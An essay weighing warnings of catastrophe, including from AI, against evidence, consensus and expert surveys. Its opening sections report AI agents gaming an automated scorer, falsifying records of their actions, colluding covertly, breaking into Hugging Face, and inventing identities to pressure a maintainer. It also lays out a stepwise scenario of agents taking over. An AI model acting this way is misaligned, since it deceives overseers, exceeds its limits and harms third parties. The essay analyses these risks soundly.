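In the larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

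Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

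Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials and told law enforcement. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, but that the company found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. The breach is observed harm, though on the scale of an ordinary data breach.

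The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

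Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

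In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or presented false results as real.

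### A trial with laboratory novices

A randomised trial gave a less alarming result about a different danger, that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

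Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the success rate and how much AI would help.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 73% chance of detecting an effect if AI tripled the odds of success, and a 36% chance if AI doubled them. A non-significant result therefore had a 27% chance of occurring if AI tripled the odds, and at least a 95% chance if AI made no difference:

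0.27 / 0.95 ≈ 0.28

Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a tripling at about 22%. The same calculation for a doubling gives about 40%, so the trial is decent evidence against a large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. After seeing the low success rates, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill with them are improving. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

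AI models had outscored experts on written biology tests, but in the trial they did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory. Although the trial has no direct bearing on loss of control, a warning based on test scores alone may be wrong in the same way.

### From the incidents to a catastrophe

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has described how agents like those of July could go on to take over. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating on tests that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Her account has roughly five steps:

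1. Agents ignore their operators' limits, cooperate in large numbers and tamper with records.
2. They set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it going.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's security and monitoring.
4. The company hands over so much work that the agents control the development of later systems.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, and the agents seize power.

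The July incidents are evidence for step 1. The other four steps are inferences, and the probability of the whole sequence depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If each of the four had a 50% chance once the previous steps had happened, the chance of a takeover would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%.

Step 2 also requires different behaviour from what the July agents showed. They were trying to pass a test, and Cotra herself says they were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Steps 4 and 5 depend partly on people continuing to hand over work to agents after incidents like these.

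In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) blames OpenAI more than the models. She argues that the company disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, so the models got out because "someone left the door open." She grants that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication, since they had warned for years about agents that break out and attack a third party.

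Klonick wrote four weeks before METR's report. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that they recognised was outside their tasks. Her explanation still matters for the later steps. If incidents like this happen only when engineering is careless, careful engineering should prevent worse ones, but it may not if agents become harder to contain as they become more capable.

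The refinery deaths of 1924 proved that tetraethyl lead could kill but showed little about the danger of exhaust fumes. Similarly, the July incidents prove that agents can act against their operators' wishes, but they are much weaker evidence that agents could keep control of anything once people tried to take it back.

### Hill's viewpoints applied to AI

Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints for judging whether one thing causes another. The table shows which of them anyone can assess for what happened in July, and which for a catastrophe.

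| Viewpoint | Unauthorised actions by agents | Catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Partly: 21% of runs with one model and 3% with another | No |
| Consistency | Yes: 44 incidents, across major developers | No |
| Specificity | Barely: several faults in the set-up occurred together | No |
| Temporality | Yes: logs record the order of events | No |
| Biological gradient | Not yet: this needs the same test on models of rising ability | No |
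| Plausibility | Yes: a very hard task gives an agent a reason to look for ways round the rules | By argument only |
| Coherence | Yes: the agents' recorded reasoning fits their actions | By argument only |
| Experiment | Yes: testers can change one condition and run the test again | Only for single steps |
| Analogy | Yes: earlier models cheated on tests | Weakly: other species, other technologies |

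Most of the entries in the last column are "no" because those viewpoints require comparing cases where the harm occurred with cases where it did not, and no such catastrophe has occurred. The remaining viewpoints are plausibility, coherence and analogy, which depend more than the others on the judgement of whoever applies them.

For the smaller claim, AI researchers are better placed than Doll and Hill were. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke, which left room for Fisher's objections. But a testing body can run the same model hundreds of times and randomly choose which runs get a solvable task, or an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI's agents had no such instruction. This experiment could show how much of the behaviour came from the set-up and how much from the model.

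### How much proof governments should want

The dispute over standards of proof began before these incidents. In September 2024, California was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because laws passed before the risks are well understood may do more harm than good. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial measured something close to this by comparing access to both AI and the internet with access to the internet alone.

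Casper and colleagues reply that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 also asked for more evidence, and that this delayed regulation long after it was needed. They print three unlabelled quotations from the debates on tobacco, climate and AI and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure.

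Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules can, for example, require developers to register large models, let outsiders assess the risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing evidence.

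The best answer to the comparison with tobacco is that people also ask for more evidence about false alarms, and they are sometimes right to, as Americans who doubted the case against saccharin were. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had reviewed dozens of studies of people, so the tobacco companies were asking for proof that already existed, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape control on a catastrophic scale. Tobacco is a precedent for acting on strong evidence, which Bommasani's group also favours. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, so ozone is a better precedent for acting on an extrapolation, although the ban cost little.

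This answer does not affect the case for process rules, on which the two camps are fairly close. The 2024 statement supported more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models and called for ways to report harm. It also proposed a plan setting out in advance which policy should follow which finding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts prediction and modelling as evidence, along with observed harm. This differs greatly from Kehoe's rule, under which action must wait for proof of injury.

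Casper and colleagues fairly complain that the 2024 statement gave regulators no definite role. A weakness of their own argument is that they call the downside of making developers register their systems "practically negligible" without estimating it. Still, people can support such rules without agreeing about AI takeovers. Klonick, for example, wants mandatory incident reports and independent audits of containment because she thinks AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners.

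Burdensome restrictions, such as a halt to more capable models, are harder to agree on. Hill wanted stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, and the evidence for Cotra's later steps would not meet his standard for giving up cigarettes. But extinction would be a far greater loss than any he considered. Kehoe and DuPont both promised to stop if someone showed that their products were harmful, but neither said what evidence would be enough. A plan with agreed triggers would at least avoid that problem.

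### A hazard with no smaller harm first

Waiting for observed harm makes sense only if a hazard does limited damage before it does catastrophic damage. Cigarettes killed people one at a time, and each death added to the evidence. An AI takeover might not be preceded by smaller harms, because a system able to plan one would have reason to cooperate until it could succeed. Its operators might never see a failed attempt, and it would be too late to learn from a successful one.

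Casper and colleagues draw a comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Cotra fears that later agents will be better at hiding what they have done, and is not sure that people will get another warning as clear as the one in July.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a danger can give warning signs before it causes any smaller harms. Challenger's engineers had safety warnings, which they neglected partly because the earlier flights had gone well. A nuclear chain reaction also has a threshold, and physicists can tell that it is near before anything explodes. A chain lasts for about 10 fissions when each fission causes an average of 0.9 more, and for about 100 when the average is 0.99.

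AI Impacts uses "warning shot" for a catastrophe that makes people take larger ones seriously, and "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, whether or not it does damage. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did too little harm to measure, yet it reinforced a tightening of American safety rules. The July incidents were warning signs by AI Impacts' definition.

Critics object that nobody can test a claim about a catastrophe that comes without warning. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a large one should occur, even though nobody has seen one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such relationship connects small AI incidents to large ones.

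A forecaster's record doesn't help much either, because someone who always exaggerates tiny risks can still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

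The objection is strong against any precise probability of extinction but weaker against the warning as a whole, provided that warners are consistent about what counts as evidence. Suppose that an incident like July's attack on Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening this year if AI is on course to escape control, and a 30% chance if it is not. The attack then doubles the odds that AI is on course to escape control. A year without such an incident would have multiplied those odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Anyone who treats the attack as strong evidence for the warning must therefore count quiet years against it. Anyone who expects a dangerous system to stay hidden should treat both the attack and quiet years as weaker evidence.

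At the end of August 2026, Cotra also wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a hidden operation inside an AI company. Researchers could check this by testing agents in a sealed copy of a company's network, without waiting for one to try it on the real network.

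## Scientific consensus as a test of a warning

Few people can check a calculation about chlorine in the stratosphere or interpret an AI agent's logs, so most ask whether the relevant scientists agree. A scientific consensus exists when researchers in a field treat a question as settled, and it shows in their reviews, official assessments and published papers. Consensus is a good test of a warning if scientists come to agree on true warnings but not on false alarms. It is useful only if they agree before most of the damage is done.

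### How long agreement took

The dates below are rough, because scientists rarely come to agree in a single year. "Agreement" means the first broad verdict by experts or an official body, and "action" means the first notable government measure.

| Hazard | First serious warning | Agreement | Years to agreement | Action | Years from agreement to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950, hospital studies | 1964, Surgeon General's committee | 14 | 1965, US warning labels | 1 |
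| Asbestos and scarred lungs | 1898, Deane | 1930, Merewether and Price | 32 | 1931, British dust rules | 1 |
| Asbestos and cancer | 1935, first case report | 1964, link with mesothelioma | 29 | 1999, British ban | 35 |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922, Clark | Mid-1980s, government advisers | About 63 | 1976, court upholds US limits | About 10 years before agreement |
| Ozone layer | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1988, international panel | 14 | 1978, US spray-can ban | 10 years before agreement |
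| Global warming | 1965, Johnson's advisers | 1995, IPCC | 30 | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 2 |
| Coronaviruses from bats | 2007, Cheng's review | 2020, after the outbreak | 13 | 2020, lockdowns | 0 |
| Chain reaction | 1933, Szilard | 1941, MAUD report | 8 | 1942, Manhattan Project | 1 |

The last column makes governments' responses look better than they were. The British dust rules left out most people who handled asbestos, and the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, set none for developing countries. The response to the warning about a nuclear chain reaction was to build the atomic bomb. Virologists had expected another pandemic long before 2020 but did not agree on which virus would cause it.

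Only one of the eight warnings won agreement within ten years. Anyone who had rejected warnings that lacked a consensus after a decade would have rejected the other seven. Even if no false alarm ever wins agreement that quickly, the likelihood ratio for a warning that still lacks it is:

(7/8) / 1 = 0.875

The odds that the warning is true would therefore fall by only an eighth. They would probably fall further in a fairer sample, because people tell these stories to illustrate delay and leave out warnings that were heeded quickly. In November 1961, for example, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the maker of thalidomide that the drug might be causing birth defects, and the company withdrew it within two weeks.

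Scientific agreement is stronger evidence for a warning than a lack of agreement is against it. Climate scientists never agreed that an ice age was coming, and the government's scientific advisers split 4 to 3 over saccharin.

### Measuring agreement

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes published a short survey of climate research in *Science*. She examined the abstracts of 928 papers from 1993 to 2003 that a database had indexed under "global climate change". Three-quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was warming the planet. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None rejected the consensus view. If the 928 were a random sample, the share of all such papers rejecting it would very probably be below 3/928, or about 0.3%.

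Oreskes counted papers about the effects of warming, or ways to limit it, as accepting that humans were causing it. That is reasonable, but the researchers may have just relied on other people's work about the cause. Her sample also begins 28 years after the warning to President Johnson. Peterson counted papers from 1965 to 1979 and found that most already pointed to warming. That count would have helped people sooner.

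Surveys like these require someone to read and classify the papers, and critics can dispute the classification. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) by looking only at which papers cite which. They treated each body of research as a network and had a computer divide it into groups of papers that mostly cite one another. The strength of the division, called modularity, is the share of citations that stay within a group minus the share expected if citations were random.

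Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If scientists cited papers at random, about half of the citations would stay within a camp. If 90% actually do, the modularity is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If only 55% do, it is 0.05. Shwed and Bearman argue that as scientists come to agree, the camps matter less to the structure of the citation network. The method assumes that scientists mostly cite work they agree with, as The Conversation explains.

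Smoking research in the 1950s followed a pattern called cyclical, in which scientists kept returning to the same question. Climate research followed a spiral, in which each answer quickly led to new questions. Research on the false alarm about vaccines and autism stayed flat, because scientists were responding to outside critics whose objections were irrelevant to the science. The method was also tested on coffee, which scientists now agree does not cause cancer.

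The measure can mislead. For smoking, it indicated strong disagreement in the 1970s, well after the Surgeon General's report. A grant summary on Grantome traces this to scientists who were working on a safer cigarette. Such work would make little sense if ordinary cigarettes were harmless, so the division need not mean that scientists doubted the danger. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals, found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, but dropped sharply in the late 1990s, when the journals began labelling articles by discipline. Modularity can therefore reflect specialisation as well as disagreement.

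Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method treats citations that attack a paper the same as citations that support it. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that separating the two would require expert judgement, which the method was meant to avoid. That is a fair defence of its purpose, but the citation network could look united even if two camps constantly cited each other to disagree. The method also requires a large literature on one question, which a new warning rarely has.

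### When agreement is evidence

Scientists may agree because they know something, or because they share a mistake. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed a way to tell the difference in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He argued that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when it meets these conditions:

- Several independent lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
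- The people who agree are socially diverse, for example in their politics, countries and employers.
- They share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.

The first condition matters because additional endorsements add little evidence when the experts rely on the same argument. Suppose one expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If all ten endorsements were based only on the same paper, together they would multiply the odds by about 1.5.

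The consensus on smoking met the first condition because it rested on studies of hospital patients, studies that followed doctors for years, and experiments on animals. The consensus on warming was diverse, since it included both Exxon's own scientists and researchers with no stake in oil.

The experts who unanimously advised President Ford in March 1976 to vaccinate the country against swine flu did worse. Their case for expecting a pandemic relied on a few earlier ones, which different arguments counted differently. But they had agreed on a policy, which they could support without thinking a pandemic was likely, so it was a mistake to read their unanimous vote as a forecast.

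Ozone is an exception of another kind, because the United States banned CFC sprays before scientists reached a consensus. The ban shows that governments don't need to wait for consensus when a precaution is cheap, though it doesn't make consensus a worse sign of whether a warning is true.

Reason's *Scientific Consensus Redux* argues that many past consensuses were wrong. People also circulate lists of mavericks whom colleagues ridiculed and who proved right. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on one such list and was not very impressed. For example, Svante Arrhenius barely got his degree after proposing that charged atoms carry electricity through solutions, but he won a Nobel Prize for the idea less than twenty years later, so his colleagues did not resist it for long. Lists of failed consensuses and vindicated mavericks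 cannot show how often a consensus is wrong, because people compile them from memorable cases.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

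| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" long-run effect | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

In 2023, some respondents were asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 answered. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

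The median doubled between the last two surveys, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 51% of the latest respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

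The low response rate is a serious weakness. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. If all the non-respondents thought the chance was under 10%, only about 5% of all invited researchers would put it at 10% or more (0.10 × 51%). If all the non-respondents put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but people with strong views may be more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how much a self-selected group can differ, with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject giving an average of 50.5% beforehand in answer to a similar question. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

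AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the project's method by pointing out that four differently worded questions about the risk produced medians of 5 or 10% in 2023. Questions about timing are much more sensitive to wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date for even odds was 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are 56 years apart. The same people probably don't have a precise idea of the chance of extinction.

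The answers also predate the incidents of July 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. But the poll is small, and the term "major risk" is vague.

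### Agreement on attention and on odds

Many researchers agree that the danger from AI deserves attention, even though they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Bill McKibben and hundreds of others signed in 2023, calls for reducing this danger to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and doesn't explain how extinction would happen. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, people who put that chance at 2% and at 50% can both support it. Their signatures show that they think the chance is high enough to matter, but don't reveal their estimates.

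*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. Its evidence includes the statement and a 2023 survey question on which 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The claim is defensible if "significant" means worth addressing. The survey result does not show that researchers agree the probability is high, because the other 62% gave lower figures.

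Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing partly on Wikipedia, lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They do not all refer to the same outcome or period, but those differences can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold gap.

Twenty-five researchers, including the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which they called a "short consensus paper". They agreed that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, but acknowledged a "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

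More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They largely agreed that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, and that methods for managing the risks were getting better but still insufficient.

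Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8%, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these estimates are little evidence about the risk of extinction.

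In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. For the next five years, 34% preferred faster AI development, 34% preferred slower development and 29% preferred the current pace. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results do not contradict one another, because someone can favour safety research, put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

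By Miller's conditions, the agreement about AI is strongest on the modest claims. Companies, a government institute and independent researchers have all documented agents that exceed their limits, and experts from many countries think current safeguards are inadequate. Researchers disagree about what would count as evidence on loss of control, and their opinions vary partly with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive progress. Company researchers may know more about what their systems can do, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join those companies.

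## The people who warn: studies of ignored experts

When experts disagree as widely as AI researchers do, outsiders often try to work out which of them to trust. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked on national security in the White House, offered a method for doing so in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, an article comparing the September 2001 attacks with COVID-19, recounts that Clarke himself was the adviser who warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks.

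Clarke told Big Think that investigations after a disaster almost always turn up an expert who had predicted it from data while other experts disagreed. He and Eddy looked for what seven such people, whom they call Cassandras, had in common. They then applied the pattern to seven people who were warning of disasters at the time, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

### The Cassandra Coefficient

Clarke and Eddy call their scheme the Cassandra Coefficient. The Washington Times (2017) reports that it has 24 factors in four parts, and that the user rates each part high, medium, low or absent. Each factor below raises the rating.

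| Part | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | A response is available; nothing like it has happened before; experts wrongly agree that the risk is low; the problem is overwhelmingly large; it sounds like science fiction; it is too obvious to notice |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have other plans; they cannot follow the technical case; they dislike the only remedy; they fear looking foolish; they settle for a token response; they cannot pick out the unusual warning |
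| The warner | Proven technical expertise; reliance on data; an off-putting manner; unconventional thinking; a habit of asking questions; a sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety |
| The critics | They demand scientific certainty; they have a stake in the matter; they are not experts; they say that now is not the time |

Clarke considers the warner the most important part. In another interview with Big Think, he said that Cassandras are internationally recognised experts who usually run the programme that collects the data and have typically never predicted a disaster before. They feel obliged to speak, and become more strident when people ignore or ridicule them.

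### Madoff's fraud, scored

Bernard Madoff ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, until it collapsed in December 2008. By Clarke's account, the analyst Harry Markopolos had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, six times with formulas and charts showing the fraud, but the lawyers he spoke to did not understand them.

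Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, worked through all 24 factors for this case. His verdicts add up as follows:

| Part | Supports the warning | Does not | Unclear | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | 1 | 2 | 3 | Low |
| The decision-makers | 3 | 2 | 2 | Moderate |
| The warner | 5 | 1 | 1 | High |
| The critics | 1 | 3 | 0 | Low |

McCluskey concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority. He also doubted that the mathematics was the obstacle, because the SEC could have noticed that many experts distrusted Madoff and asked them for simple ways to catch him lying.

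On his reading, the scheme does poorly on one of the cases Clarke and Eddy built it from. He expected them to dispute some of his ratings, but users who disagree that much will get different answers from the same scheme. Control Global, an engineering website, published two experts' ratings of one of the book's current warnings, that a cyber incident in the computers that run power stations and factories could cause a catastrophe. The experts were Dale Peterson and Joe Weiss, who gives that warning in the book and had known Clarke since 2001. They gave the same rating on 4 of 17 factors, and Weiss rated the other 13 higher. On four of those 13, Peterson's rating was low and Weiss's was high or very high.

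### The missing false alarms

Most of the 24 factors help explain why people ignore a warning but have little to do with whether it is true. Officials are likely to dismiss a claim that sounds like science fiction or would be very expensive to act on, whether it is true or false. To rate one factor, that experts wrongly agree the risk is low, a person must already know whether the experts are wrong.

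Paul Ehrlich would have scored quite well. He relied on population data, felt a duty to speak, annoyed many people and predicted an enormous disaster. He would have lost points for writing outside his own field and for saying that famine was unavoidable. Other experts criticise James Hansen's forecast of rapid sea-level rise for "leaps of faith" but never call his data wrong, which Clarke thinks counts in the forecast's favour. But Ehrlich's data on population growth were also right, and his mistake was to infer famine from that growth.

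Clarke and Eddy briefly discuss Ehrlich and the year-2000 bug, but they did not score any mistaken warners for comparison, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for any of their factors. A reader of Clarke's essay *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette illustrated the danger of studying only warners who were right. The reader imagined a blog for every major city, each forecasting a severe slump there. If there were 500 blogs and each city had a 2% chance of a slump, about ten blogs would look prophetic.

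McCluskey makes the same objection to the book's chapter on the banks. Its Cassandra is the analyst Meredith Whitney, who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. McCluskey says that thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about companies, and that he ignores most of them. Whitney's next famous warning, in December 2010, was that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, but nothing on that scale happened.

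Even the people who warned correctly did not all have every trait. Clarke describes the seismologist who warned about the Fukushima nuclear plant as quiet. McCluskey notes that another Japanese warner persuaded people to protect a different nuclear site from tsunamis. The only difference he could find in the book between the two was that the successful one seemed more confident or louder. Someone can also be right about a danger but wrong about the remedy. Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, predicted that a new terrorist group would seize large cities, as ISIS did. The Washington Times' reviewer doubts Clarke and Eddy's claim that arming the Syrian opposition, as Ford advised, would have prevented this.

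Hindsight makes such records look better than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to think the ending they heard had been likely all along.

Roberta Wohlstetter had already described the problem in her study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. She drew on 39 volumes of congressional hearings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. She found that the United States had never had so complete a picture of an enemy, but she did not simply blame officials. "After the event, of course, a signal is always clear," she wrote. Before the attack, officials had to find that signal among many others that pointed elsewhere.

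Clarke's own account of Fukushima shows how a warning can sound more impressive when retold. In the book, the warning comes from Yukinobu Okamura, who raised the tsunami danger with regulators in 2009, 38 years after the first reactor began operating. But Clarke told Big Think that someone had warned of a tsunami before the plant was built.

Studying successful warnings alongside failed ones would be more informative than studying failures alone. Erik Dahl did this for surprise attacks, in work that Burkett (2017) reviewed in the CIA's journal. Dahl found that officials seldom acted on broad warnings about an enemy's intentions, but did act on precise ones if they were already inclined to listen. This helps explain which true warnings people heed, but a researcher who wanted to learn which warnings are true would also need to study false alarms, in which intelligence officers feared plots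 that nobody was planning.

### The warnings of 2017

The book's second half is a fairer test, because Clarke and Eddy chose those seven warnings before they knew the outcome.

| Danger | Warner | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | Laurie Garrett, journalist | COVID-19 killed millions of people |
| Misuse of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes | Jennifer Doudna, biochemist | A Chinese researcher announced gene-edited babies in 2018, but no wider disaster has followed |
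| Sea level rising by several metres | James Hansen, climate scientist | Undecided, since he spoke of 50 years at the earliest |
| Cyber incidents in industrial control systems | Joe Weiss, engineer | Damaging attacks, but no catastrophe on the scale he feared |
| An asteroid impact | David Morrison, astronomer | No city hit; a NASA spacecraft shifted a small asteroid's orbit in 2022 |
| Nuclear winter | Alan Robock, climate scientist | Untested, because no one has fought a nuclear war |
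| Superintelligent AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Undecided; agents have broken out of tests, but none has taken over |

One warning has clearly come true, one has partly come true, and none has failed, but most of them could not have failed in nine years. For example, InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* describes Robock's forecast as what would follow if countries fired 100 or more nuclear weapons at each other, so the absence of such a war does not count against it.

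Hansen's warning is easier to check in principle. A sea level rise of 5 metres in 50 years would average 10 centimetres a year, and satellites have measured a rise of about 9 centimetres in three decades. But he expects the rise to accelerate, so a slow start does not refute him.

Garrett's success is also somewhat less impressive because, at the past rate of about four pandemics a century, anyone who predicted one in 2017 had about a 31% chance of being right by 2026. In National Geographic, another writer recalls that most of the expert sources for her own book on new diseases, published a year before Garrett's, expected influenza. *She predicted the coronavirus. What does she foresee next?* (Bruni 2020) reports that Garrett called herself "a double Cassandra" because she had also foreseen the impact of HIV. Clarke's rule that Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before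 would have made her second warning less credible.

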